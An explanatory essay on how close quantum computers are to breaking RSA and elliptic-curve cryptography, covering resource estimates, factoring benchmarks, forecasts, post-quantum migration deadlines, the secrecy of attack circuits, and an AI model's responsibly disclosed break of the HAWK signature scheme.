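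Atoms avoid the wiring problem because laser beams can bring any two of them together. This lets Cain and colleagues encode 1,480 logical qubits in a block with 5,278 data qubits, fewer than four per logical qubit. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array and, separately, run error-corrected operations on up to 500, but nobody has combined the two. Each cycle of error checks took several milliseconds in recent experiments, while the estimates assume one millisecond. The 97-day version also assumes that the machine can perform more than a thousand Toffoli gates in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call its figures preliminary.

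The cat-qubit estimate has the smallest spacetime volume of the RSA-2048 estimates, but it rests on the strongest assumption. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field that can oscillate in two opposite ways. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while errors in the sign of the superposition increase only linearly. If bit flips are rare enough, the error-correcting code only has to correct the sign errors, which takes far fewer qubits.

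Londe's team assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. A run uses 22,593 qubits for nearly eight hours, or about 20 qubit-years, so even at that rate a flip would occur in roughly one run out of five. Measured times between flips are far shorter. The team estimates that if a qubit lasted only about an hour between flips, an extra layer of correction would raise the requirement to about 45,000 qubits.

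The cat design needs about a fortieth as many physical qubits as Gidney's, and almost all of that reduction comes from the hardware and the error-correcting code that suits it. The algorithm makes almost no difference, since both designs use about 1,400 logical qubits and around 7 billion Toffoli gates. Gidney's design needs about 640 physical qubits for each logical one, while the cat design needs 16.

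Unusual assumptions have produced low estimates before. Jaques mentions a 2021 estimate of only 13,436 qubits, which relied on a special memory, and a 2023 estimate of 349,133 cat qubits. He does not doubt the calculations, but thinks it is more useful to ask whether anyone has built the hardware. The recent estimates also come from organisations with an interest in the answer. Londe and most of his co-authors work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and Cain and colleagues are at Oratomic, a company working on atomic machines. These interests are a reason to treat their assumptions as goals rather than forecasts, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong.

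AI's documented role in this work has so far been modest. Babbush and colleagues say that AI techniques have recently sped up the search for better error-correcting codes, but don't say by how much. Londe's team used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to review the text and some of the code, rewrite some sections and draw some figures. The team checked all of its output. Neither paper credits AI with the ideas behind its estimate.

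### Ideas counted as doublings of hardware

Jaques, who maintains a chart of quantum computers and the machines needed to break various keys, compares theoretical progress with engineering by treating a cut in the qubits needed as equivalent to a proportional increase in the qubits available. Gidney's 2025 paper cut the estimate for RSA-2048 from 20 million qubits to a million, a factor of 20, or about 4.3 doublings. Building a chip that year with 2,100 qubits, instead of the 105 on Willow, would have brought an attack closer by the same amount. A machine with a million qubits would still need about 9,500 times as many as Willow had, or another 13.2 doublings.

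If the number of qubits doubled every two years, 4.3 doublings would take more than eight years. Jaques notes that hardware has not yet shown steady exponential growth, so there is no reliable rate for converting doublings into years. The conversion also counts only qubits, and measured by spacetime volume, Gidney's estimate was worth about 0.6 of a doubling. Qubit count matters more for building the first code-breaking machine, while spacetime volume matters more for breaking many keys once a machine exists.

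Converting the gap in qubits into doublings is less meaningful for the 2026 estimates. The cat-qubit machine would have only 215 times as many qubits as Willow, or under eight doublings, but Willow does not contain cat qubits. High-rate codes on superconducting chips reduce the number of qubits required tenfold, but Jaques lists other gaps. The best chips with suitable connections have about a third as many qubits as other leading devices and twice the error rate. Their connections must also become at least five times longer, and each qubit needs ten connections instead of six.

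In 2021, Jaques wrote that the requirements for breaking RSA probably wouldn't change much. After Gidney's paper he admitted the mistake, but said he would be "quite surprised" by an estimate of 100,000 qubits and "truly shocked" by anything lower. He reasoned that an attack would need at least 1,024 logical qubits, half the key's length in bits. Even with an extremely fast algorithm, each logical qubit would take about 242 physical qubits in a surface code, or around a quarter of a million altogether. Very dense storage might reduce the total to 100,000.

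He had also extended the trend in past estimates, which reached 39,000 qubits in 2035, but he did not expect the real figure to fall that far. The Pinnacle estimate fell below 100,000 within a year, and the cat-qubit estimate fell below 39,000 nine years earlier than the trend implied. Neither result refutes his calculation for the surface code, because both use other codes. But he was wrong to expect that those codes would remain impractical even in theory. In 2026 he still thought the surface code was the best choice, but he was much less confident, and he no longer considered it reasonable to be sure that quantum attacks are far off.

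Aaronson reacted more calmly to Pinnacle. He had already assumed that better codes would reduce the size of the machine needed, and he guessed that the new estimate might bring the breaking of RSA-2048 forward by a few months, though he said he didn't know. A forecaster who expects such improvements should not move the date forward by the full amount that each new paper implies, because the forecast already includes part of that progress.

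### An incomplete idea

Shor's 1994 algorithm left open how to deal with noise and how to fit the calculation into a machine of reasonable size. Researchers have worked on the size problem ever since. Counting only designs that lay the qubits out on a flat grid, they cut the estimated number needed by a factor of a thousand between 2012 and 2025, or about ten halvings. The 2012 estimate was 23 doublings above the 105 qubits in Willow, so new ideas, rather than larger machines, have closed more than two-fifths of that gap.

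If a laboratory had owned a reliable flat grid of a million qubits in 2012, it could not have broken RSA-2048 with the methods known then, because the best estimate was that this would take a thousand times as many. In 2025 the same machine could have done it, using better circuits and codes. In the years between there would have been a hardware overhang, in which the machine was powerful enough but the methods for using it had not been found. An algorithm that lacks hardware may therefore also need further ideas to make that hardware sufficient.

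Nobody needed a large quantum computer to find these ideas. The Ekerå–Håstad shortcut appeared 23 years after Shor's algorithm. The identity behind it is a line of school algebra, although showing that a short exponent gives enough information took more work. Residue arithmetic was familiar long before anyone applied it to this problem. Theorists might have found either method much sooner, and anyone who expected RSA to fall only when machines reached a billion qubits would have picked too late a date, even with a perfect forecast of the hardware.

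## Whether code-breaking would arrive suddenly

Quantum computers have improved for decades, and estimates of the machine size needed for Shor's algorithm have fallen, but the largest number anyone has properly factored with the algorithm is still 15, as it was in 2001. The record could stay tiny until shortly before real keys are broken. Steady progress might produce a sudden result for three reasons: error correction works only when the error rate is below a threshold, longer keys take a quantum attacker little extra work to break, and machines too small to break codes may not be useful for anything else. None of these implies an overnight jump, and on recent estimates a few years would probably separate a convincing demonstration from an attack on RSA-2048.

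### Why 15 was easy and 21 is not

As an exercise, Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, extrapolates the record for the largest number factored by a quantum computer. If quantum computers factored 15 in 2001 and 21 about ten years later, the record grew by half a bit in a decade. At that rate, they would reach 1,024-bit numbers in about 20,000 years.

The trend is meaningless because 15 is an unusually easy case. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) compares the circuits for factoring 15 and 21 by counting their entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits. He reports 21 gates for the circuit that factored 15, although the parts he lists add up to 18. His own circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405 gates, more than a hundred times as many.

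Both circuits consist mainly of multiplications by g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on. With g = 2, the multipliers are:

For 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
For 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4

Six of the eight steps in factoring 15 multiply by 1, which requires no work, but none of the ten steps in factoring 21 do. The first multiplication takes almost no work for either number, because the register always starts at 1 and the circuit only has to write in a known answer. This saves half of the remaining work for 15 but only a tenth of the work for 21.

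Factoring 15 therefore needs only one multiplication, by 4, and it is unusually easy. Because 15 is one less than 16, multiplying a four-bit number by 4 modulo 15 rotates its bits by two places, which takes only two conditional swaps. For instance, 7 is 0111 in binary, and 4 × 7 leaves remainder 13, which is 1101. There is no such shortcut modulo 21, where the best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 takes 41 Toffoli gates. Multiplying by 16 takes the same number, so the nine remaining steps take 369 Toffoli gates, which account for 2,214 of the 2,405 entangling gates. Choosing a different g does not remove 15's advantage.

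If each entangling gate fails one time in a thousand, the circuit for factoring 15 runs without error about 98% of the time, and the circuit for factoring 21 about 9% of the time. Gidney thinks that factoring 21 will most plausibly require error correction, because its circuit has a hundred times as many gates and so needs an error rate a hundred times lower. Error correction could multiply the number of qubits by a hundred, in which case factoring 21 would take about ten thousand times the resources of factoring 15.

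Experimenters have reported factoring 21 and much larger numbers, but mostly by avoiding the multiplications. Gidney cites a paper by Smolin and colleagues on circuits that nobody could have designed without information equivalent to knowing the factors. Suppose someone factoring N = 21 chooses g = 8. Since 8² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 21, the remainders of the powers of 8 alternate between 8 and 1, and the circuit needs hardly any gates. But for any g of order 2 except N − 1, gcd(g − 1, N) is a factor of N. In this case gcd(7, 21) = 7, so anyone who has found this g can factor 21 without a quantum computer.

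Gutmann and Neuhaus made a related criticism by reproducing quantum factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (Schneier, 2025) quotes their complaint that experimenters pick numbers whose two factors differ in only a few bits. Such numbers are easy to factor by hand. For example, the square root of 1,022,117 is just under 1,011, and 1,011² is larger than the number by 4, or 2². The factors are therefore 1,011 − 2 and 1,011 + 2, or 1,009 and 1,013. Properly made RSA keys never have factors this close together. Gutmann and Neuhaus also object to experiments in which an ordinary computer first transforms the number into something easier to factor.

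The QDay Prize competition rewarded whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on an existing machine, with the aim of encouraging honest records. Gidney's (2026) criticism in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* persuaded the organisers to start looking for another way to measure progress.

### Once error correction works

Crossing the error-correction threshold speeds up later improvement but does not itself break any codes. Google's Willow chip crossed it in 2024, and the factoring record did not change.

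Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, expects the quality of the best available qubits to rise drastically within a few years. In a 2014 experiment, nine qubits protected one ordinary bit with a half-life of about 100 microseconds. By 2024, Google's codes of the same kind were limited mainly by bursts of errors that came about once an hour, so they could store a bit tens of millions of times longer. Full logical qubits, which need protection from both bit flips and phase flips, are still far less reliable, but the same exponential effect applies to them.

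As a result, a much longer calculation needs surprisingly few extra qubits. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, almost 18 million times as many as his circuit for factoring 21, so logical errors must be rarer by at least that factor. If physical gates fail one time in a thousand, increasing a surface code's distance by two makes logical errors about ten times rarer, so eight such increases are enough. If distance 9 were enough to factor 21, RSA-2048 would need distance 25. Each logical qubit would then take 1,249 physical qubits instead of 161, less than eight times as many. The machine would also need more logical qubits, roughly in proportion to the length of the key.

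In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce at least a small nuclear explosion. A more informative question would have been how much uranium-235 and plutonium they had made, and how much a bomb required. For quantum computers, he suggests asking about the error rates of two-qubit gates and about the threshold and overhead of error correction.

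The comparison is a good answer to anyone who takes the lack of small results as proof that nothing is happening, but it works less well as a prediction of what comes next. A bomb needs a critical mass to explode at all, whereas an error-corrected quantum computer could factor 15, then 35, then a 32-bit number as it grew. Aaronson accepts this, and expects the advance to look explosive from outside but continuous to anyone watching closely.

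Babbush and colleagues are less confident that people would have time to react. They think quantum computing advances in jumps, when a design overcomes an obstacle such as linking several modules, and that counting qubits or broken keys doesn't capture this. If a design overcomes all its obstacles before it can break a 32-bit elliptic-curve key, it might break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. Their method uses about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, so the longer key needs eight times as many, or three doublings. Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, likewise warns that by the time a quantum computer factors a 32-bit number, code-breaking will be uncomfortably close.

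This is persuasive for a design that only needs more copies of parts that already work. But a team might break a 32-bit key on a single chip and then spend years learning to connect several chips. In that case, the small result would give plenty of warning.

### Machines with nothing to do

An ordinary computer can simulate about 40 qubits, so an error-corrected quantum computer with fewer than 40 logical qubits cannot do anything new. Breaking RSA-2048 takes around 1,400 logical qubits. Jaques thinks that much of the range in between may be a "dead zone", in which quantum computers keep growing but still do nothing new or interesting. If so, code-breaking might be the first application that most people notice.

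A dead zone would make progress harder to see without making the hardware improve any faster. It could even stop the hardware from improving, and Jaques sometimes wonders whether the industry can get through it without an intermediate product to sell. A longer dead zone would make code-breaking more startling if it arrived, but would also make investors more likely to give up first.

Chemistry is the most promising intermediate use. Some methods for simulating molecules are designed to tolerate noise and might work without full error correction, but nobody has proved that they do. Fully error-corrected methods are more dependable but need larger machines. In 2021 Jaques judged that breaking elliptic-curve keys would take roughly the same resources as simulating FeMoco, a molecule involved in turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia. If that still holds, one of the best-known applications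 in chemistry would give little or no warning of code-breaking.

Smaller error-corrected machines may also have uses that nobody has thought of yet. Preskill's Quantum Frontiers post *Beyond NISQ* proposes the names "megaquop" for a machine that can perform about a million quantum operations and "gigaquop" for one that can perform about a billion. Babbush and colleagues' attack on elliptic curves takes 70 million Toffoli gates, which puts it between the two. A new use would have to run at or not far above the megaquop stage to give customers a reason to pay for the next machine before code-breaking starts.

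The dead zone may not be completely empty. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that a machine with 70 logical qubits took 15 minutes to do what would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. But a task that is hard for a supercomputer may not be worth doing. In 2019 Google's Sycamore chip beat ordinary computers at a problem that Jaques calls useless.

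### From a 512-bit benchmark to RSA-2048

The cat-qubit estimates of October 2026 give a way to measure the gap between a serious demonstration and a real attack. Londe's team proposes an intermediate benchmark of finding a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime when the secret exponent has 80 bits. Ordinary computers can already do this, but the quantum version uses every component of the attack on RSA-2048, some of which factoring a 128-bit number would not need. Primes of this size have also protected real traffic. A 2015 scan found that 8.4% of the million most popular domains accepted them.

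The benchmark needs 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes, while RSA-2048 needs 22,593 cat qubits and about three days. That is 3.39 times as many qubits, or about 1.8 doublings. For ordinary computers using the number field sieve, the work doubles 53 times in going from a 512-bit number to a 2,048-bit one.

The 1.8 figure may be too low, because the larger calculation also needs better qubits. The benchmark works if a cat qubit goes about two months between bit flips, while the RSA-2048 estimate assumes about a hundred years. A machine just good enough for the benchmark would have to use the 45,000-qubit version of the attack, which adds a layer of error correction and is 2.8 doublings above the benchmark. The table converts both gaps into years.

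| Number of qubits doubles every | Wait if qubits also improve (22,593 qubits) | Wait with extra error correction (45,000 qubits) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 years | 5.3 years | 8.3 years |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. A larger machine must also stay stable for longer, because each run takes nearly eight hours for RSA-2048, compared with two and a half minutes for the benchmark.

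The gap is small partly because even the benchmark needs a fairly large machine. It uses 32 physical qubits for each logical one, twice as many as the attack on RSA-2048, probably because equipment such as magic-state factories takes up a larger share of a small machine. Six of the nearly eight doublings between Willow and the RSA-2048 machine come before the benchmark. If growth were steady, anyone who waited until a machine met the benchmark before replacing RSA would have used more than three-quarters of the available time.

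An anonymous user made a similar estimate in a forum discussion of a post by Aaronson. If quantum computers followed something like Moore's law, the user wrote, they would factor a 1,024-bit number only about five years after factoring 21, because the two are about five doublings apart. Gidney also joined the discussion, but said only that factoring is a bad benchmark now and will be a good one later.

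Five years is probably too short, even at the one doubling a year that the user's assumptions imply. Those assumptions count only logical qubits, but the longer calculation would also need six or seven times as many physical qubits for each logical one, which adds almost three doublings. The total of about eight doublings would take eight years at one a year, or sixteen at one every two years. The same user suspected that the first number factored with error correction might be in the thousands, because a faulty machine can find the factors of 21 by luck, so factoring it would prove little.

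A quantum computer won't raise the overall factoring record until it beats ordinary computers, which reached 896 bits in September 2026. Going from 896 to 2,048 bits takes only 1.2 doublings of the key length, and the number of logical qubits needed grows roughly in proportion. If the number of qubits doubled every one to three years, quantum computers would cover that range in about one to four years, or slightly longer with the extra error correction. At the rate the record has grown since 1999, the same increase would take 81 years. The record would rise quickly, but it would probably pass through several intermediate sizes.

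### Slow machines and expensive keys

In *Quantum Investment Bros*, Aaronson expects "smooth sailing" to larger numbers once a fault-tolerant machine has run Shor's algorithm, even if it only factors 15. He calls such a run before the 2028 US presidential election a live possibility, but says he does not know how fast the factored numbers will grow afterwards.

The first step has already taken a while. Aaronson (2023), in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*, wrote that it should already be possible to demonstrate Shor's algorithm on encoded qubits, for tiny numbers. In April 2026 he noted that nobody had yet run it on a fault-tolerant machine. In November, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, reported running two other small algorithms entirely from fault-tolerant components, so factoring 15 this way may be close. The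 delay is only weak evidence that progress will be gradual, since laboratories may have had more interesting things to try.

Even after a quantum computer breaks its first real key, most other keys could stay safe for some time. This happened with ordinary computers. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* notes that someone had factored a 116-digit number by 1991, but factoring a particular 116-digit number was still an achievement in 1996.

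The length of the delay would depend on the type of machine. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "fast-clock" computers, which use superconducting circuits, light or silicon, from "slow-clock" computers, which use neutral atoms or trapped ions and take a hundred to a thousand times as long for each basic operation. If, for illustration, either type cost a billion dollars and ran without a break for five years, the estimates in the previous section would give the following costs.

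| Target and machine | Time per key | Keys broken in five years | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, movable atoms | 97 days | 19 | $53 million |
| RSA-2048, superconducting grid | 5 days | 368 | $2.7 million |
| 256-bit elliptic curve, superconducting grid | 18 minutes | 146,000 | about $6,800 |

If the first code-breaking machine used atoms and attacked RSA, its owner would have to choose a few very valuable targets, and ordinary users would have years to change their keys. The large effort needed to break each key would protect users much less if the machine used superconducting circuits and attacked elliptic curves.

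The same difference matters for Bitcoin. A slow machine could spend days or weeks on a public key that has been visible for years. To steal a payment in transit, the attacker has to find the private key before the network records the payment, which takes about ten minutes on average. Babbush and colleagues estimate that for a nine-minute attack, a fast machine would have to devote 25,000 physical qubits to making magic states, and a slow machine would need 2.5 million. They therefore expect slow machines to threaten only long-exposed keys at first, while the earliest fast machines could probably also attack payments in transit. Even then, a nine-minute attack on a Bitcoin payment would succeed slightly less than 41% of the time.

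A few broken keys could still do a lot of damage. Some cryptocurrency systems rely on a fixed public number with a secret counterpart that the creators were supposed to destroy. An attacker who recovered the secret with one quantum calculation could exploit it repeatedly on an ordinary computer. Keys that authenticate software updates are similarly valuable, since one update with a forged signature could reach every device that trusts the key.

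People outside the leading laboratories might also miss the gradual progress. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum programmes to become more secretive as they approach code-breaking, and think the first evidence of a working machine could be a theft recorded on a blockchain. They see a public demonstration on a 32-bit elliptic curve more as a sign that it may already be too late to adopt post-quantum cryptography than as a prompt to do so.

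Progress in error correction gives earlier warning. In spring 2026 Jaques listed several milestones that he considered more informative than factoring records, including a logical qubit that lasts more than a second, two-qubit gates or magic-state cultivation on a surface code, and a high-rate code running on ions or atoms. By October, laboratories had reported both the gates and the cultivation, but the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm had not changed.

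## What more than thirty years of warning achieved

Shor's algorithm was itself the earliest warning about code-breaking quantum computers. Shor published it openly, although nobody could say when a machine would be able to run it.

A government could have kept Shor's algorithm secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a system equivalent to RSA, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. If a government mathematician had found Shor's algorithm first and the agency had kept that secret too, one government could have tried to build a quantum computer to run it while everyone else went on trusting RSA. Other cryptographers would have had little reason to look for replacements. Because Shor published, they knew about the threat, though not when it would arrive.

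### Secrets that must outlast the machine

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer is available. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing keys afterwards does not protect the copies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

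Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the planning problem to three quantities:

x = the number of years the information must stay secret
y = the number of years it will take to replace the vulnerable cryptography
z = the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists

If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early.

Suppose a hospital sends patient records that must stay private for 15 years. It needs eight years from the end of 2026 to change its systems, and the machine arrives 12 years after that date, at the end of 2038. Then x + y is 23, which exceeds z by 11. Any record sent since the end of 2023 will still be sensitive when the machine arrives, and the hospital will go on using the old keys until the end of 2034, so the machine could read 11 years of sensitive records. Three of those years have already passed, and even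 an instant migration would not protect the records sent during them.

| Machine arrives at the end of | x + y − z | Records at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 19 years | sent from 2016 to 2034 |
| 2038 | 11 years | sent from 2024 to 2034 |
| 2049 | 0 years | none |

The rule for signatures is more forgiving, since y only has to be smaller than z. An attacker who learns to forge a login in 2038 gains nothing from a system that stopped accepting the old signatures in 2034. But y can be very long. If a gas meter has a chip that can only ever accept updates signed with one elliptic-curve key, replacing the cryptography means replacing the meter, and y could be 20 years if the meter lasts that long. DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

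### From research to deadlines

A few public-key systems from the late 1970s happened to resist Shor's algorithm, among them Robert McEliece's, which uses error-correcting codes. They were bulky, and few people used them. Research on alternatives grew slowly after 1994, and specialists held their first workshop on the subject in 2006.

Most of the replacements now in use rely on lattice problems, which one can think of as equations with small errors in them. If the secret is the pair (3, 5) and the arithmetic is modulo 17, the sums 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 and 9 × 3 + 2 × 5 leave remainders 13 and 3, and anyone who sees both equations can solve them for the pair. Errors of +1 and −1 change the remainders to 14 and 2, and solving the equations then gives the wrong pair, (5, 4). With two unknowns, an attacker can try every small error. But the middle version of the main standard has 768 unknowns, and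 nobody has found a way to extract them efficiently with the quantum Fourier transform.

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements, and 69 complete proposals entered the first round. Entrants spent years trying to break each other's designs. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. In August 2024 NIST published the first three standards from this process: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two use lattices, while SLH-DSA uses hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints.

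Deadlines followed, and some were later brought forward. In 2024 NIST set the phase-out dates mentioned earlier. In spring 2026 Google set itself a target of 2029, and Cloudflare did the same a week after Google and Oratomic published their new estimates (Cloudflare, 2026, *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security*). In June the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) ordered US agencies to convert their most important civilian systems by the end of 2030 for key agreement and by the end of 2031 for signatures. In December Cloudflare brought its date forward again, to 2027, and attributed the change to AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026, *Cloudflare will be fully post-quantum in 2027*).

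| Date set | Organisation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated by 2030, disallowed by 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | Google | Own systems by 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | Own systems by 2029 |
| June 2026 | White House | Key agreement by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 |
| December 2026 | Cloudflare | Own systems by end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Own systems by mid-2027 |

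NIST's dates may also change. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the institute is reassessing its current standards and will soon issue a faster timetable. Google still cited 2029 in *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published two days after the NSA's December call to hurry.

### What had changed by late 2026

The most visible success is in key agreement. By Cloudflare's own count, reported in GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to its network now use post-quantum methods to agree on a key, up from just over 65% in April. Almost none of the people connecting did anything to bring this about. In 2022 Cloudflare switched the feature on for every website it serves, and browser makers then shipped updates that used it.

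However, the figure covers only the connection between visitors and Cloudflare. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that Cloudflare opens a separate connection to a website's own server, and that this connection may use a different encryption method. Someone recording traffic there could still collect data that a quantum computer would be able to decrypt.

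Signatures are much further behind. The same 73% of connections still use classical certificates, the signed documents that prove a website's identity. One reason is that post-quantum signatures are larger. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and a browser usually checks several signatures for each new connection. Cloudflare's answer is the Merkle Tree Certificate. One signature covers a large batch of certificates, and each website sends a short proof that its own is in the batch. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company has applied to four root programs, which decide whose certificates browsers and operating systems trust.

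Adding new signatures isn't enough, either. As long as a browser accepts the old kind, an attacker who can forge one can pretend to be a website that never upgraded. Websites also have to keep serving people with old browsers. Cloudflare wrote in April that organisations must also replace every password and access token that passed through the vulnerable system, and that all this would take years rather than months.

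For a long time there was a sound argument for replacing signatures last, since they protect nothing from an eavesdropper who is only storing data. The argument fails if a quantum computer that can break them may be close, because Cloudflare considers forged signatures worse than leaked data. Electronic passports, identity cards and the start-up checks on computers also depend on elliptic-curve signatures, according to Babbush and colleagues.

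Bitcoin's problem is political as well as technical. No central authority can order its users to change, post-quantum signatures are larger, and earlier proposals to make the network carry more data led to bitter splits. Babbush and colleagues value the coins that nobody can move to new keys at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They suggest that governments make it legal to recover these coins under regulation, as with sunken treasure, so that criminals and hostile states don't get them all. They would also encourage Bitcoin's users to make the coins unspendable first. Many holders would regard that as confiscation, so they seem unlikely to agree quickly.

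### Forecasts of the date

Mosca's inequality needs a value for z, and specialists have disagreed about it by decades. In 2015 Mosca himself put the chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 with a quantum computer by 2026 at one in seven, and by 2031 at one in two. The first date has come without a machine, which was the outcome he thought likelier, so it counts only slightly against him. Taken at face value, his numbers now imply

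(1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7) = 5/12

or about a 42% chance by 2031.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extrapolated to a far later date. They combined the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines into one index and assumed that exponential progress would continue. They gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation on superconducting qubits before 2026, and less than 5% that a machine able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. The first forecast roughly held up. By the end of 2025 superconducting chips could protect a logical qubit, but gates between logical qubits had only reached first demonstrations. The second looks shakier, because the model extrapolated improvements in hardware but not the fall in what the attack requires. That requirement has since dropped twentyfold on a flat grid of qubits.

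Mosca and Marco Piani also survey specialists each year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They ask how likely it is that, by various dates, a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Respondents choose from bands of probability. In 2023 the average chance within ten years was 17% using the bottom of each band and 31% using the top. In 2024 the figures were 19% and 34%. The rise is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it appears, because the ten-year window ended in 2034 instead of 2033, and respondents whose beliefs about the date had not changed would have given slightly higher answers.

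Opinion moved more clearly after 2024. Looking back on 2025, Aaronson wrote that several types of hardware had met or exceeded his expectations, and that he now took company plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. In April 2026 he said he could not rule out a code-breaking machine within three or four years. Gidney puts the chance of such a machine by 2030 at roughly 10%. He is far more confident about the quality of logical gates by then, so most of his doubt is presumably about building enough logical qubits.

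According to Cloudflare, typical forecasts were 2035 or later until the spring of 2026, when new estimates brought the date forward significantly. Cloudflare also inferred from Google's sudden emphasis on signatures that Google was worried about 2030. That may be right, but because Cloudflare was partly relying on Google's behavior, the two companies' 2029 targets are not independent forecasts. The targets are also deadlines, which a careful company sets well before the date it thinks most likely. Aaronson recommends assuming a late date when promising useful applications and an early one when protecting secrets.

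### How much to publish

At the end of 2025 Aaronson predicted that people who estimate the resources needed to break real codes would at some point stop publishing their estimates, and said they might already have stopped. He compared quantum researchers with the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Frisch and Lise Meitner had explained nuclear fission in the journal *Nature* in February 1939, but in March 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result only through military channels.

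Three months later Google published its estimate for elliptic curves and kept the circuits secret. To show that the circuits existed, Babbush and colleagues supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. They wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as input, computes a fingerprint of it and uses the fingerprint to generate 9,024 test problems, so the designers could not pick easy ones. The program runs the circuit on every problem, checks the answers and counts the gates and qubits. Cryptographic software then turns the run into a short certificate that anyone can verify.

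The tests would almost certainly catch a circuit that often fails. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for 1% of inputs would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁹ of passing all 9,024 tests, and one that was wrong for 0.1% would have a chance of about 1 in 8,000. But the certificate covers only the circuits tested, which have at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates and are building blocks that the full attack uses repeatedly. It does not cover the number of physical qubits, which depends on ordinary error-correction calculations that readers have to check for themselves.

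Babbush and colleagues justify the secrecy by saying that repairs would be difficult. Someone who finds a bug in a program normally tells its makers, gives them a few months to fix it and then publishes, but nobody can replace elliptic-curve cryptography in a few months. The team still wanted to release a credible estimate, because people need to know how close the danger is and because an unsupported estimate could frighten cryptocurrency holders. Oratomic also left some details out of its paper.

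Cryptographers whom Aaronson respects told him that the comparison with 1940 was wrong. They said that their field has decades of experience with this question and that the answer is to publish. Aaronson doubts that withholding the circuits will help for long, since other groups now know that smaller ones exist. A commenter on his earlier post objected that any organisation that can build a quantum computer with half a million qubits can surely find people to write an efficient program for it.

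If so, the secrecy mainly hinders attackers who can build the machine but cannot design the circuits, and there may be few of them.

Google's case also differs from that of Frisch and Peierls, who hid the amount of uranium a bomb needed because an enemy who knew it would have seen that a bomb was worth attempting. Google published the equivalent number and hid the design. It could do this because the people at risk can change their codes once they know the number, whereas no city could have made itself immune to a bomb.

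### Breaks that need no new machine

Two events in 2026 came with far less warning than Shor's algorithm gave. The first was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard and that experts had reviewed for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

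HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had already proved that an attacker who found a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could use it in an attack, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could feasibly be found in HAWK's lattice until the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

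The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) also recounts. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, which gave them about a month of private warning, with no public warning. No harm followed, because nobody had deployed the scheme. This was a small hardware overhang, since ordinary computers were already fast enough to run the attack but nobody had yet thought of it.

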